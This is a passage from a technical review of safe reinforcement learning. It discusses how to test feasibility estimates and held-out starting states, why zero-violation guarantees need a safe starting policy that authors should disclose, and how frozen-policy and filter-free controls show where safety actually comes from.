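The third option is a *learned estimate*. RESPO trains a neural network p(s) to estimate the probability that even a very safe policy will violate the constraint after starting in state s. At each step, the training target is

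> max { u(s), γ p(s′) },

where s′ is the next state and u(s) is 1 if the current state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. An unsafe state thus gets the value 1, which spreads back to the states that lead to it. This works without a model and in systems with many state variables, but discounting again makes distant dangers look smaller. With γ = 0.99, a state that leads to a certain crash in 100 steps gets a value of only 0.37. A tester who treats every value below 0.5 as feasible would get this state wrong.

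The estimate also has to describe a very safe policy, while the training data come from a policy that is still learning. RESPO handles this by updating p more slowly than the policy but faster than the Lagrange multiplier. When Ganai and colleagues updated p much faster or much more slowly on two Safety Gym tasks, the reward fell. They explain that fast updates make p describe the current policy, and that with slow updates the multiplier can grow too large before p is accurate. The experiment is only indirect evidence about the feasible set, because it measured reward and cost and did not compare p with an exact set.

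Learned estimates can also be wrong in states that training rarely reached. In the test with a point on a line, FAITH's estimate closely matched the exact feasible set in the states its policy visited. But when Zhang and colleagues trained without runs from a backup controller, which seeks the least harmful actions, the share of feasible starts that stayed safe fell from 100 to 84 per cent and varied widely between training runs. They suspect the estimate had become unreliable for situations missing from the data. They describe their learned value as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

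This weakness matters for testing because new starts are often in regions that training rarely reached. An estimate learned alongside a policy may be wrong in the same places as the policy. A tester can reduce this risk by training the estimate separately, on data from a wide range of starts, and checking it against a reference controller. Starts that remain uncertain should form a separate group with its own crash rate.

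### New draws, wider ranges and new layouts

A *held-out start* is a starting state used for testing but not for training or tuning. Suppose the vehicle trained with starts from 20 to 40 m at 8 to 10 m/s. A start at 27.3 m and 9.1 m/s may be new, but it comes from the training distribution. A start at 12 m/s is outside the training range, and a road with a second obstacle is a new layout. Each tests a different kind of generalization.

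Testing a policy on new starting states drawn from the training distribution shows whether it has merely memorized its training starts. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on between 1 and 100 random seeds and tested them on 100 others. Each seed determined the starting state. About ten training seeds were enough for a simulated two-link pendulum, and five for an arm that throws a ball into a box. When the arm had to hit the right one of five boxes, even 100 seeds left a clear gap between training and test results. These results concern reward, but safety can also depend on memorized starts.

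Starts outside the training range are a harder test. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues warned in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) that the standard robot simulations used very narrow starts, which led to policies that worked only near one path. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), Reda, Tao and van de Panne measured the effect on simulated walking robots, which by default start with almost the same joint angles every time. They drew each angle from a share κ of the joint's full range instead, and compared policies trained on these wider starts with policies trained on the default ones. The table gives the average reward on the wider starts.

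| Robot and width of the starts | Trained on the same wide starts | Trained on the default starts |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, κ = 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Two-legged walker, κ = 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| Two-legged walker, κ = 1 | 585 | 10 |
| Four-legged ant, κ = 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| Half-cheetah, κ = 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |

The walker trained on the default starts earned 2,459 when tested on them, but lost about three quarters of that reward on the wider starts at κ = 0.3. A walker trained on those wider starts did almost as well on them as the first walker did on the default starts. The wider starts are therefore not much harder, and the first walker's loss is a clear failure to generalize. At κ = 1, even the walker trained on the κ = 1 starts earned only 585, so much of the drop reflects harder or perhaps impossible starts. The half-cheetah lost nothing by training on the default starts.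 Reda and colleagues think the half-cheetah and the ant depend less on their starts because they are stable after a fall and quickly settle into similar positions.

This older work studied reward and used no safety constraint, but its method suits safety tests well because the policy trained on the wider range of starting states can act as a reference controller. If that policy stays safe from a starting state and the original policy doesn't, the original policy has failed where staying safe was feasible.

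A new layout changes the feasible set and may also produce observations the policy has never received. If a robot crashes in a new room after starting from a new position, the tester can't tell which change caused the crash. The tests should therefore include new positions in familiar rooms, familiar kinds of position in new rooms, and both changes together.

### Choosing the starts

Testing from a regular grid of starting states shows where a policy fails. On a grid of distances and speeds, the braking policy's failures would form a clear block above 10.95 m/s, suggesting that its fixed braking distance is the cause. But with more than a few state variables, a grid needs too many runs.

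Random starts are practical with any number of variables, and sampling them from the mix of starts expected in use gives a direct estimate of the mean cost in use. But they rarely include unusual situations. In one of So and colleagues' driving tasks, a few starts required the car to overtake through a narrow gap. FGE learned to do this safely, but the car crashed under a method that concentrated on starts where its value estimates disagreed.

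FGE succeeded by changing the mix of training starts. Some starts come from the original distribution. Others come from the region that a learned classifier still labels as infeasible, in case a better policy can handle them. The rest are starts that an earlier version of the policy handled but the current one probably does not. On a hopping robot that had to cross a gap between two platforms, FGE eventually used a third of its samples on the gap. A tester can also concentrate on difficult starts, but must then weight the results by how common each kind of start is in use. Otherwise the mean will make the policy look less safe than it is.

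Starts near the edge of the feasible set leave the least room for error. If the vehicle starts with half a metre more than its minimum stopping distance, at speeds spread evenly from 0 to 15 m/s, the example policy crashes from 27 per cent of starts, compared with 16 per cent of feasible starts in the random sample.

The half-metre margin allows for small errors in the estimated edge, but it may not be enough. If the real brakes deliver 4.8 m/s² instead of 5, a vehicle at 12 m/s needs 15 m to stop, so a start at 14.9 m is infeasible even though it looked feasible. The margin should be at least as large as the likely error in the estimate.

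If the edge is unknown, a tester can estimate it by running a reference controller from different distances. At 10 m/s, the controller fails from 8 m and succeeds from 30 m, so the tester tries 19 m next and keeps halving the remaining interval. Eight runs locate the controller's limit to within 10 cm, but the best possible policy may succeed from closer. The search also assumes a single boundary between failure and success, which may not hold for a walking robot.

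The chosen starts also have to be physically possible. Random joint angles can put a robot's leg through its own body or through the floor. A tester can avoid this by recording states from the runs of several policies and starting the tests from those states. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does something similar in a general test without safety constraints. In each layout, an earlier policy makes 100 runs to find the rooms it can reach, and the new policy then starts from 10 random positions in each of those rooms. Each of these rooms gets the same number of tests regardless of its size, but rooms the earlier policy never reached get none.

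It helps to compare two policies on individual starts as well as overall rates, because a new policy can handle difficult starts yet fail from easy ones that the old policy handled. Using policies trained on uniformly random starts as the baseline, So and colleagues measure these gains and losses separately. A method that trained against an adversary gained the second-largest number of difficult starts on three of five tasks, but it consistently lost the most starts that the baseline could handle.

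Finally, a starting state is no longer held out once its result has influenced the policy. For the test on a line, Zhang and colleagues saved several versions of each policy, chose the safest version using one set of starting states and reported that version's results on another. If an engineer moves the vehicle's braking point to 15 m after seeing the crash that started at 12 m/s, the revised policy needs a test on new starting states, including speeds above 12.2 m/s, where 15 m is too short a distance to stop in.

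## Which methods need a policy that is already safe, and why must they say so?

The tests so far run a finished policy without updating it. Some methods are also meant to guarantee that every policy they run *during* learning meets the constraint. No method can guarantee this on an unknown system without prior knowledge, so these methods start with something that is already safe, most often a *safe starting policy*, which meets the constraint before learning begins.

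### Why zero violations require prior knowledge

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study one of the simplest control problems in which this need arises. A system has a position x, and at each step a controller chooses a push u. The next position is

> xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + b uₜ + wₜ,

where a and b are fixed numbers that the controller does not know, and w is random noise with a mean of zero. The controller tries to keep the position near zero with small pushes. The safety constraint requires the expected next position, a x + b u, to stay between two limits at every step.

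Suppose the limits are −1 and 1 and the system is at 0.5. If a is 4, doing nothing takes the system to 2 on average. If b is 1, a push of −1.5 keeps it at 0.5 on average instead. But if a is 1 and b is 2, the same push takes the system to −2.5, and if b is negative, the push moves the system the wrong way. For any push the controller chooses, some pair of values for a and b makes that push unsafe.

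Schiffer and Janson conclude that without prior knowledge no first action is guaranteed to be safe. This is not strictly true, because their system starts at exactly zero, where doing nothing is safe for every a and b. But doing nothing there gives the controller no information about a and b, and the noise then moves the system away from zero, so no action is guaranteed to be safe at the second step.

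Knowing a range for a and b helps only if the range is narrow enough. At position 1, with b known to be 1, a safe push must be −3 or lower if a is 4, but −2 or higher if a is 1. If a could be anything from 1 to 4, no push is safe for every value.

Schiffer and Janson therefore assume a known range and a known controller that keeps the expected position within the limits, with a little room to spare. Their algorithm first runs this controller with random variation added to its pushes, so that it can estimate a and b. The spare room keeps the system safe despite the variation. This phase takes about T^(2/3) of the T steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, or 10,000 steps out of a million. They write that, apart from the spare room, the assumption amounts to being able to identify one safe controller, without which safe learning is clearly impossible. They know of no result that gives the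 exact amount of prior knowledge needed. Their analysis covers only one-dimensional systems, but the impossibility also applies to systems with more dimensions, which include one-dimensional systems as a special case.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) also points out that, without further assumptions, a learner in a constrained decision process with unknown costs and dynamics has to try an action at least once to find out that it is unsafe.

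### A safe baseline policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give their learner a baseline policy π⁰ with a known expected cost c⁰ below the budget d. The setting has finitely many states and actions. Before each episode, their algorithm, OptPess-LP, estimates the costs and dynamics from past data. It then raises each cost by an allowance for error, which shrinks as the data grow, and follows a two-part rule:

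The method runs π⁰ if the raised cost estimate for π⁰ is at least (d + c⁰)/2. Otherwise, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those with a raised cost estimate of at most d.

With high probability, the true cost of every policy is no higher than its raised estimate, so any policy that the second part selects is safe. The first part applies while the data are still too poor to show that any policy is safe, and the guarantee then relies entirely on π⁰.

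With a budget of 25 and a baseline cost of 15, the learner can try other policies once the raised estimate for the baseline drops below 20, so the allowance for error must be less than 5. If the baseline cost is 20, the allowance must be less than 2.5. Halving the allowance takes about four times as much data because it shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. The bound on lost reward also grows as the margin between the budget and the baseline cost, d − c⁰, shrinks.

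If the baseline is unsafe, the same rule keeps running it. Suppose its true cost is 30 but the designer believes it is 15. The raised estimate will almost certainly never fall below 30, let alone 20, so the algorithm will run the unsafe baseline in every episode. More data cannot correct this, because the rule has no other policy to fall back on.

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) uses a similar rule for a learner that first explores without any reward and later plans for whatever reward it receives. The learner sometimes acts at random to gather data on all actions. If it does so with probability ε₀ at each of t steps in an episode, the expected cost rises by at most ε₀t, on a scale where no episode costs more than 1. The baseline's margin below the budget has to cover this increase, so a baseline that only just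 meets the budget does not allow any exploration. With a budget of 0.25 and a baseline cost of 0.20, a learner that may randomize at two steps must do so with a probability below 2.5 per cent at each.

### A known safe set or a feasible first policy

Some methods start from a set of states and actions that the designer knows to be safe. The learner enlarges this set using a limit on how quickly safety can change between neighbouring points. Suppose an engineer knows that the braking vehicle, travelling at 10 m/s, stops safely if it brakes fully from 20 m, and that braking a metre later reduces the final clearance by at most 2 m. The first run, from 20 m, leaves a clearance of 10 m, so braking from 15 m must also be safe. Braking from 15 m leaves 5 m, which makes 12.5 m safe, and so on towards the true limit of 10 m. Each later run relies on the clearance measured in the run before, but the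 first relies on the engineer already knowing that 20 m is safe. If the brakes delivered only 2 m/s², the vehicle would need 25 m to stop and would crash on the first run.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes safe Bayesian optimization, a technique for tuning a few parameters, as an early example of this approach. It says methods with such guarantees are hard to scale to systems with many variables.

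An even stronger assumption is an emergency stop that works in every state. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, object that many systems have no such action. The braking vehicle has no action that can stop it in time when it is 8 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s.

Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, need a first policy that is within the budget. They typically replace the constraint with an extra term in the objective:

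> maximize R(π) + η log(d − C(π)), with η > 0.

The logarithm of the budget minus the cost falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, so a learner that takes small enough steps never reaches the limit. This guarantee holds for each new policy only if the previous one met the budget, so the first policy must meet it before training starts. If the budget is 25 and the first policy has a cost of 30, the objective contains the logarithm of −5, which is undefined.

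A program that computes only the gradient may still run without an error. The derivative of log(d − C) with respect to C is −1/(d − C). With a budget d of 25, this is −0.2 at a cost of 20, which pushes the cost down. At a cost of 30 it is +0.2, so the barrier pushes the cost further above the budget. Software for these methods should therefore check that the first policy's cost is below the budget before training starts.

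### A pretrained backup policy

A backup policy takes over from the learning policy when the system gets into danger. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues first train a safety policy in simulation, where they can start it from any state. They then freeze it and train a second policy to reach different goals. The safety policy takes control whenever it would need too many steps to bring the system back to a comfortable state, judged by the worst 10 per cent of predicted outcomes.

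They tested the method on a simulated drone and on a cart-pole, where a mistake meant the cart moved more than 2.4 m from the centre or the pole tilted by more than about 23 degrees. For the cart-pole, they trained four safety policies with different random seeds and used each in three learning runs. With one safety policy, all three runs finished without a mistake, but with the worst there were more than 25. On the drone, the worst run had 7 mistakes and some had none.

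Every cart-pole mistake happened while the safety policy was in control, so the switch to it had come too late for it to recover. In a typical failure, the networks' predictions of the safety policy's outcomes differed widely just before the mistake. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues conclude that the main cause was too little pretraining in some regions of the state space. Switching earlier eliminated mistakes in every cart-pole run, but the cart then reached few of its goals.

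The paper claims no formal guarantee, because that would require strong assumptions about the dynamics and a nearly perfect safety policy. Its results show how much the starting policy matters even when the training procedure stays the same. If the researchers had trained only the best of the four safety policies, they could have reported zero mistakes on the cart-pole.

### SOOPER: exploring with a way back

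Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, combines a learned model of the dynamics with a safe starting policy, which they call the *prior policy*. Their Assumption 4 requires this policy to meet the expected-cost budget on every model in ℱ₀, the set of all dynamics that are plausible before learning. This set can come from recorded data, or from a simulator with a bound on its error. The theory separately assumes that the real dynamics lie in ℱ₀ with high probability.

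At each step, the learning policy proposes an action a in the current state s. SOOPER then computes

> Φ = discounted cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a),

where Q is a cautious estimate of the cost of taking this action and following the prior policy afterwards. If Φ is below the budget d, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode. To make Q cautious, SOOPER adds a penalty to the cost of each step in proportion to the model's uncertainty. In practice, it measures this uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree about the next state.

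Suppose the vehicle approaches the wall at 10 m/s, any contact exceeds the budget, and the prior policy brakes fully from 20 m. The plausible models allow a braking deceleration of 4 to 5 m/s². The learning policy can then keep its speed until the vehicle is 12.5 m from the wall, the stopping distance with the weakest plausible brakes. Once the data narrow the range to between 4.8 and 5 m/s², it can continue to 10.4 m. (A hard wall breaks the smoothness assumptions of the theory, but the rule works in the same way.)

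The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode during learning meets the constraint. It also assumes Gaussian noise and smooth dynamics. The proof relies on a check at each step. SOOPER takes a proposed action only if switching to the prior policy afterwards would still keep the expected total cost below the budget, so the prior policy remains a safe fallback at the next step. At the first step, no earlier check has established this. If the first proposed action fails the check, SOOPER runs the prior policy from the start, and only Assumption 4 ensures that the episode stays within the budget.

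SOOPER needs a prior policy that is safe from every starting state. Its proof applies the safety assumption to each starting state, although the constraint is an average over them. Suppose the budget is 25 and the prior policy costs 40 from half of the starts and nothing from the other half, for an average of 20. From the costly starts, the rule will normally switch to the prior policy at once, at a cost of 40. From the others, it lets the learning policy incur a cost of almost 25. The average is then about 32.5, which exceeds the budget even though the prior policy's own average does not.

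A wrong set of models can also make SOOPER unsafe, even when its prior policy is safe. If the real brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the prior policy, which starts braking 20 m from the wall, stops the vehicle in 16.7 m. But SOOPER assumes at least 4 m/s², so it lets the learning policy continue until 12.5 m from the wall. This exploration uses up the prior policy's safety margin, and the vehicle hits the wall at 5 m/s. Testing only the prior policy on the real vehicle would not reveal this fault.

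SOOPER trains its learning policy in the learned model. A simulated episode ends whenever the rule would use the prior policy, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned. This encourages it to find safe behaviour that earns more. A bonus for visiting uncertain states helps improve the model. Wendl and colleagues prove that the total reward lost, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

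### What the SOOPER experiments tested

In their main comparison, Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER and other methods on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed between pretraining and later learning. For each task, all the methods started from the same prior policy, trained with SPiDR, which raises the cost where randomized simulators disagree. SOOPER kept its largest measured average cost within the budget on all five tasks, and the paper doesn't report that any other method did. The other methods included two standard constrained learners without a fallback rule, so starting from a safe policy was not enough by itself.

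Another experiment replaced SOOPER's learner with CRPO, one of the algorithms in the glucose study, but kept the prior policy and the fallback rule. This version also learned safely, though it earned less reward. Safety in these experiments seems to come mainly from the prior policy and the fallback rule together, and much less from the learning algorithm.

On a real remote-controlled car, SOOPER started from a policy trained in a simulator. Averaged over five random seeds, it roughly doubled the reward while meeting the constraint during training. In a second test on the car, SOOPER started from a policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and again met the constraint. But the simulator-trained policy had collected those recordings, so the second test also depended on a policy that could already drive the car.

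The paper tests "robustness to policy priors" with three safe prior policies that differ in caution and initial reward. Another test added random noise of up to 0.25 to actions on a scale from −1 to 1, although the prior policies had trained without noise. SOOPER stayed within the budget, and Wendl and colleagues explain that this works as long as the prior policy is conservative enough. None of these experiments starts from a prior policy that breaks the constraint, so they show that SOOPER can improve a safe policy but not that it can repair an unsafe one. The fallback rule suggests that it often could not, because SOOPER would fall back on the unsafe policy.

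### What is possible without a safe policy

A learner without a safe starting policy can still limit how much it violates the constraint. Liu and colleagues prove results for both situations in the same paper. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, doesn't receive a safe policy. It needs to know only that one exists and what it costs. It tightens the budget at first, relaxes it as learning proceeds, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to enforce it. With high probability, the following quantity then stays below a constant, however many episodes K the learner runs:

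> max { 0, Σₖ ( C(πₖ) − d ) }, summed over episodes k = 1 to K.

Earlier algorithms in the comparison that also had no safe policy allowed violations to grow roughly with the square root of K. But violations are summed across episodes, so low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. If the budget is 25 and the policies alternate between costs of 50 and 0, the sum is zero after every second episode, although half the policies cost twice the budget.

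The constant can also be very large. For a small problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a margin of 1, its leading term is about 200 million, ignoring logarithms and constant factors. An episode in this problem can exceed the budget by at most 10, so the theorem would allow about 20 million episodes with the largest possible violation. Such worst-case bounds are usually loose, but this one is too large to be a useful limit on the number of crashes.

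*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* does not let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. For any tolerance ε, its method breaks the constraint by ε or more in at most about K^α/ε episodes over K episodes of learning, where α is below 1. The share of such episodes falls towards zero as K grows, though perhaps slowly. If α were 0.9 and ε were 1, the bound would allow about 250,000 such episodes in the first million, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper states that its method is approximately safe in most episodes and cannot be safe in every one.

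These guarantees suit training in a simulator, where a violation wastes only computing time. If a single crash could destroy the machine, the designer needs prior knowledge and a method that uses it.

### The argument for disclosure

The case for stating a safe-start assumption next to the results has four premises:

1. The claim of zero violations holds only if the starting policy, set or backup is safe.
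2. This condition may fail on the system where someone uses the method.
3. A reader cannot tell from a count of zero violations what the condition was.
4. A comparison with methods that had no safe start is unequal.

If a safety claim should include what its users need to judge whether it applies to them, it must include the assumption that they already have a safe policy.

The proofs for OptPess-LP and SOOPER require a policy that is already safe. OptPess-LP relies on its baseline until it has enough data, and SOOPER relies on its prior policy from the first step. It is less clear whether methods with only experimental results need a safe starting policy. A Lagrangian method that starts from a safe policy might also have recovered from an unsafe one, because its penalty rises while the cost is over the budget. Experiments are needed to test whether such a method depends on its starting policy,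 but its report should still describe the one it used.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' results support the second premise, since the same pretraining procedure produced both a faultless backup policy and a poor one. Tests of SPiDR on real machines also support it, because policies trained with plain domain randomization met the constraint in simulation but broke it on the hardware. A designer could easily have chosen one of those policies as a safe starting point. The premise is weakest for a controller that has run for years on the same machine under the same conditions. Even then, a learner may take the machine into states from which the old controller has never had to recover.

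A reader can't infer from zero violations that a method contributed to safety, because a method that receives a safe policy and never changes it also has zero violations in every episode. An increase in reward would rule out this extreme case, but it would not show how much margin the starting policy had. An expert who knows the impossibility result can infer that a *guarantee* of zero violations must rest on some prior knowledge. She still can't tell whether that knowledge was a baseline policy, a safe set or a bound on the dynamics, or whether she has the same knowledge about her own system.

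The fourth premise does not hold for every paper. Wendl and colleagues gave all their methods the same prior policy, so their comparison is fair in this respect. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues compared their method with a standard learner that ignored safety and had no backup policy. On the cart-pole task, their method had 2 million steps of safety pretraining before the 500,000 steps in which they counted mistakes. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of the whole procedure, including pretraining. The paper describes the pretraining openly. Without that description, a reader might credit the entire benefit to the way the method explores.

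### Two objections

Huang and colleagues argue that a safe baseline is a reasonable assumption in practice. Many engineering systems already run on controllers verified as safe, even if they perform poorly. Designers can also train a baseline to imitate an expert, or use ordinary learning to reduce a policy's cost until it meets the limit. The argument is strong for systems such as mobile networks, which already operate under set rules. It is weaker for reducing cost through ordinary learning, because the policy breaks the limit until it has learned to meet it. That training has to take place in a simulator, which reintroduces model mismatch, or somewhere that can tolerate violations.

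This is a good reason to use the assumption, but it doesn't justify leaving it unstated. When a paper states the assumption, an operator with a verified controller knows that the method suits her system, and an operator without one knows that she needs to obtain one first.

A second objection is that every guarantee rests on assumptions, so there is no reason to single out the need for a policy that is already safe. SOOPER's theorem also assumes Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics and a model whose stated uncertainty is correct. Repeating every assumption beside every result would make a paper hard to read.

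But a safe starting policy differs from most technical assumptions in two ways. It already has the property that the method claims to preserve, whereas smooth dynamics alone do not make any policy safe. Each user also has to supply one, so someone who applies SOOPER to a new robot needs a new prior policy, and the safety of the old one is no evidence that the new one is safe. Other assumptions can matter just as much, as the vehicle with brakes of 3 m/s² shows, so the statement about the starting policy should include the range of dynamics on which the method relies. The complete list of technical conditions can stay with the theorem.

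### What the statement should contain

"We start from a safe policy" is too vague because it doesn't specify what "safe" means or the conditions under which the policy is safe. The table gives a sufficiently specific statement for a learner that starts with a hand-written braking rule. The test results are invented for illustration.

| What to state | Example for the braking vehicle |
|---|---|
| Constraint | No contact with the wall at any step |
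| Dynamics | Mass of 1,000 to 1,250 kg, brake force within 10 per cent of nominal, flat road, no wind |
| Starting states | 20 to 40 m from the wall, at 8 to 10 m/s |
| Margin | At least 1.1 m of clearance in the worst case |
| How obtained | Full braking from 15 m, based on the stopping-distance formula |
| How checked | 40 stops on a test track at 10 m/s with the heaviest load and weakest brakes; smallest clearance 1.2 m |

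The margin follows from the stated ranges. With the heaviest load and the weakest brakes, the vehicle slows at 3.6 m/s² and needs 13.9 m to stop from 10 m/s, which leaves 1.1 m if it starts braking at 15 m. If the constraint is a budget on expected cost, the margin is the budget minus the policy's estimated cost, and the statement should give the uncertainty of that estimate. For a barrier method, the same entries describe the first policy. For a known safe set, they describe the set and the assumed limit on how fast safety can change outside it. For a backup policy, the starting states must include every state from which it may have to take over, not only those in which episodes begin.

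The statement should list separately how the policy was checked, because "safe" may mean safe only in simulation. If the researchers considered several pretrained policies, it should also give the number of candidates and the results of the rejected ones. In an abstract, a shorter version is enough: "The learner had no contact with the wall during training. It started from a braking rule that was already safe for the loads, brakes and starting states in the test." A reader then knows that the result depends on the braking rule and can look up the details.

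## How can a test tell whether the method or its starting policy produced the safety?

Readers can learn from a disclosure statement that a method started from a safe policy, but not how much of the final safety came from that policy. The easiest way to find out is to use a *frozen-policy control*, which needs no new training. Testers run a saved copy of the starting policy, with learning switched off, in every test cell alongside the trained policy.

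Suppose a warehouse robot must deliver parcels without touching a shelf, and a learner starts from a slow, cautious driving policy. The figures in this table are invented and assume 200 runs per cell for each policy.

| Test cell | Contacts, frozen policy | Contacts, trained policy | Deliveries per hour, frozen | Deliveries per hour, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 | 0 | 20 | 31 |
| 25 per cent load | 0 | 0 | 19 | 28 |
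| Slippery floor | 0 | 0 | 16 | 22 |
| Held-out starts | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 |

The tester can claim that the method raised deliveries by 38 to 55 per cent and that the trained policy had no contacts in these runs. The results don't show that the method makes a robot safe or robust to loads and slippery floors, because the starting policy was already both.

Counting contacts can also miss a loss of safety. If the frozen policy never came closer than 40 cm to a shelf and the trained policy came within 6 cm, learning removed most of the margin, and the trained policy could hit the shelf in a slightly harder cell. The tester should therefore record the smallest clearance in each run.

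The tester learns more from cells in which one of the two policies fails. If the frozen policy has 30 contacts on a wet floor and the trained policy has 2, learning made the robot safer there. If the frozen policy has none and the trained policy has 9, learning made it less safe. Learning also reduced safety for the vehicle with brakes of 3 m/s² in the previous section, since SOOPER's prior policy stopped it and SOOPER did not.

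### Changing the learner and the start

The frozen policy shows that the safety was there before learning, but not whether learning would have destroyed it without the method's safeguards. To find out, the tester gives the same starting policy to an ordinary learner without safeguards. If that learner also stays free of violations, the starting policy was so cautious that the safeguards were unnecessary in this test.

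Rival methods should also get the same starting policy, starting states and tuning effort. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate published comparisons from the original code. They found that in some comparisons, only the safe method had an easier range of starting states or tuned settings. Some also made the ordinary learner continue after a crash and learn to recover from it. After they corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

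To test whether a method can create safety, the tester has to start it from unsafe policies. With a budget of 25, a mildly unsafe policy might have a cost of 28 and a clearly unsafe one a cost of 75. Both are worth testing because some methods can correct a small excess but not a large one. The starting policy exceeds the budget by design, so violations early in training don't count against the method. The useful measures are whether the cost falls to the budget, how long that takes, and how much cost accumulates on the way.

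The tester can also weaken a safe policy in steps. With a hand-written braking rule, the tester can move the braking point closer to the wall. With a neural network, the tester can use earlier versions saved during pretraining, or replace a growing share of its actions with random ones. Random actions also give the learner more varied data, which could help it, so it's better to weaken the policy in two ways and compare the results.

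Sometimes a method's theory predicts how the starting policy will affect the test result. With a budget of 25, OptPess-LP needs about a hundred times as much data to stop using a baseline policy that costs 24 as one that costs 15, and it will almost certainly never stop using one that costs 26. A plot of final cost against baseline cost should therefore stay under the budget for baseline costs up to 25 and exceed it above that.

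Finally, the tester can keep the starting policy and change the dynamics until the policy fails. A rule that starts braking 15 m from a wall stops a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s if the brakes deliver at least 3.33 m/s². At 3 m/s², the vehicle hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. A method that can restore safety should learn to brake from about 17 m, whereas one that only falls back on the rule will keep hitting the wall.

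The table gives the result that each of three explanations predicts.

| Test | The start was so cautious that any learner would stay safe | The method keeps a safe start safe | The method can also make an unsafe start safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner from the same safe start | No violations | Violations | Violations |
| Mildly or clearly unsafe start | Cost stays over the budget | Cost stays over the budget | Cost falls to the budget |
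| Start weakened by degrees | Final cost rises with the start's own cost | Final cost within the budget until the start exceeds it | Final cost always within the budget |
| Dynamics changed until the start fails | Violations continue | Violations continue | Violations stop after some learning |

Real results may fall between the columns. For example, a method could repair a starting policy with a cost of 28 but fail to repair one with a cost of 75. The tester should then report roughly how high the starting cost can be before the method fails.

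### Policies that are safe because they hardly move

A random starting policy can be one of the safest, even though it seems an obvious choice for an unsafe one. An untrained network often outputs actions near zero, and the random noise the learner adds to explore largely cancels out. Suppose a robot moves 1 cm left or right at random at each of 1,000 steps. It typically ends up about 32 cm from where it started and reaches a hazard 1 m away in only about one episode in 600. If it always moved in the same direction, it would cover 10 m.

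A method that "learns from scratch" with no violations may therefore have started with a safe policy that nobody designed. This happens only where standing still is safe. An untrained policy lets the braking vehicle roll into the wall and usually crashes a drone.

The cost in the first iteration shows whether the starting policy was already safe. If the reward or the distance travelled is also near zero, the policy is probably safe because the robot barely moves. The cost may then rise as the robot learns to move and fall again as it learns to avoid hazards, so an average over training can hide the low cost at the start.

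Published tables often leave out the figure needed for this check. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) tabulates costs in the final epoch (a block of 30,000 training steps) and the average cost over all of training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) gives the share of all training steps that violated a constraint. For a simulated drone trained in the ordinary way, that share was 82.8 per cent, so inactivity can't have kept the drone safe for long.

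In the Safety Gym comparison from the first section, CERL stayed within the cost budget of 25 throughout training, so its starting policy must have done so too. A run on the same layouts with all actions set to zero would show whether standing still is enough to stay within budget. This control is even easier to run than the frozen policy. If the do-nothing run stays within budget, the tester should add starting states where inactivity is dangerous, such as a robot already rolling towards a hazard, and report cost per metre travelled.

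### Running a policy with and without its filter

A safety filter raises the same question as a safe starting policy, because it too can provide safety before any learning. Suppose the braking vehicle earns reward for approaching the wall quickly, and its filter brakes fully at the last safe moment. A policy that never brakes then earns the highest reward and never touches the wall, but without the filter the vehicle hits it at 10 m/s.

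Training under the filter gives the learner no reason to avoid this. At 10 m from the wall, the filter replaces accelerating, coasting and gentle braking with full braking, so all three earn the same reward. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) explains that common learning methods can then overvalue unsafe actions. The filter also keeps the system out of near-collision states, so the policy never learns what to do in them.

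The test used simulated robots that had to cross an arena without touching each other or any obstacle. During training, a filter that knew every robot's position corrected their actions. The finished policies ran without the filter. One variant used SAC, an ordinary learning method. Another used implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from the actions the robots carried out after filtering. *Distillation* adds artificial near-collision states to training and teaches the policy to copy the filter's response to them. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision for policies trained with three robots.

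| Training under the filter | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| IQL | 8.0 | 100.0 |
| SAC with distillation | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| IQL with distillation | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Distillation alone | 0.0 | 2.0 |

All of SAC's robots reached their goals in the three-robot test, so reporting only task success would have made SAC look perfect. The last row shows that the safety came from imitation. A policy that copied a simple controller's filtered actions, without reinforcement learning, had the fewest collisions in the 16-robot test. Reinforcement learning mainly raised the share of robots that reached their goals, from 92.6 to 99.6 per cent.

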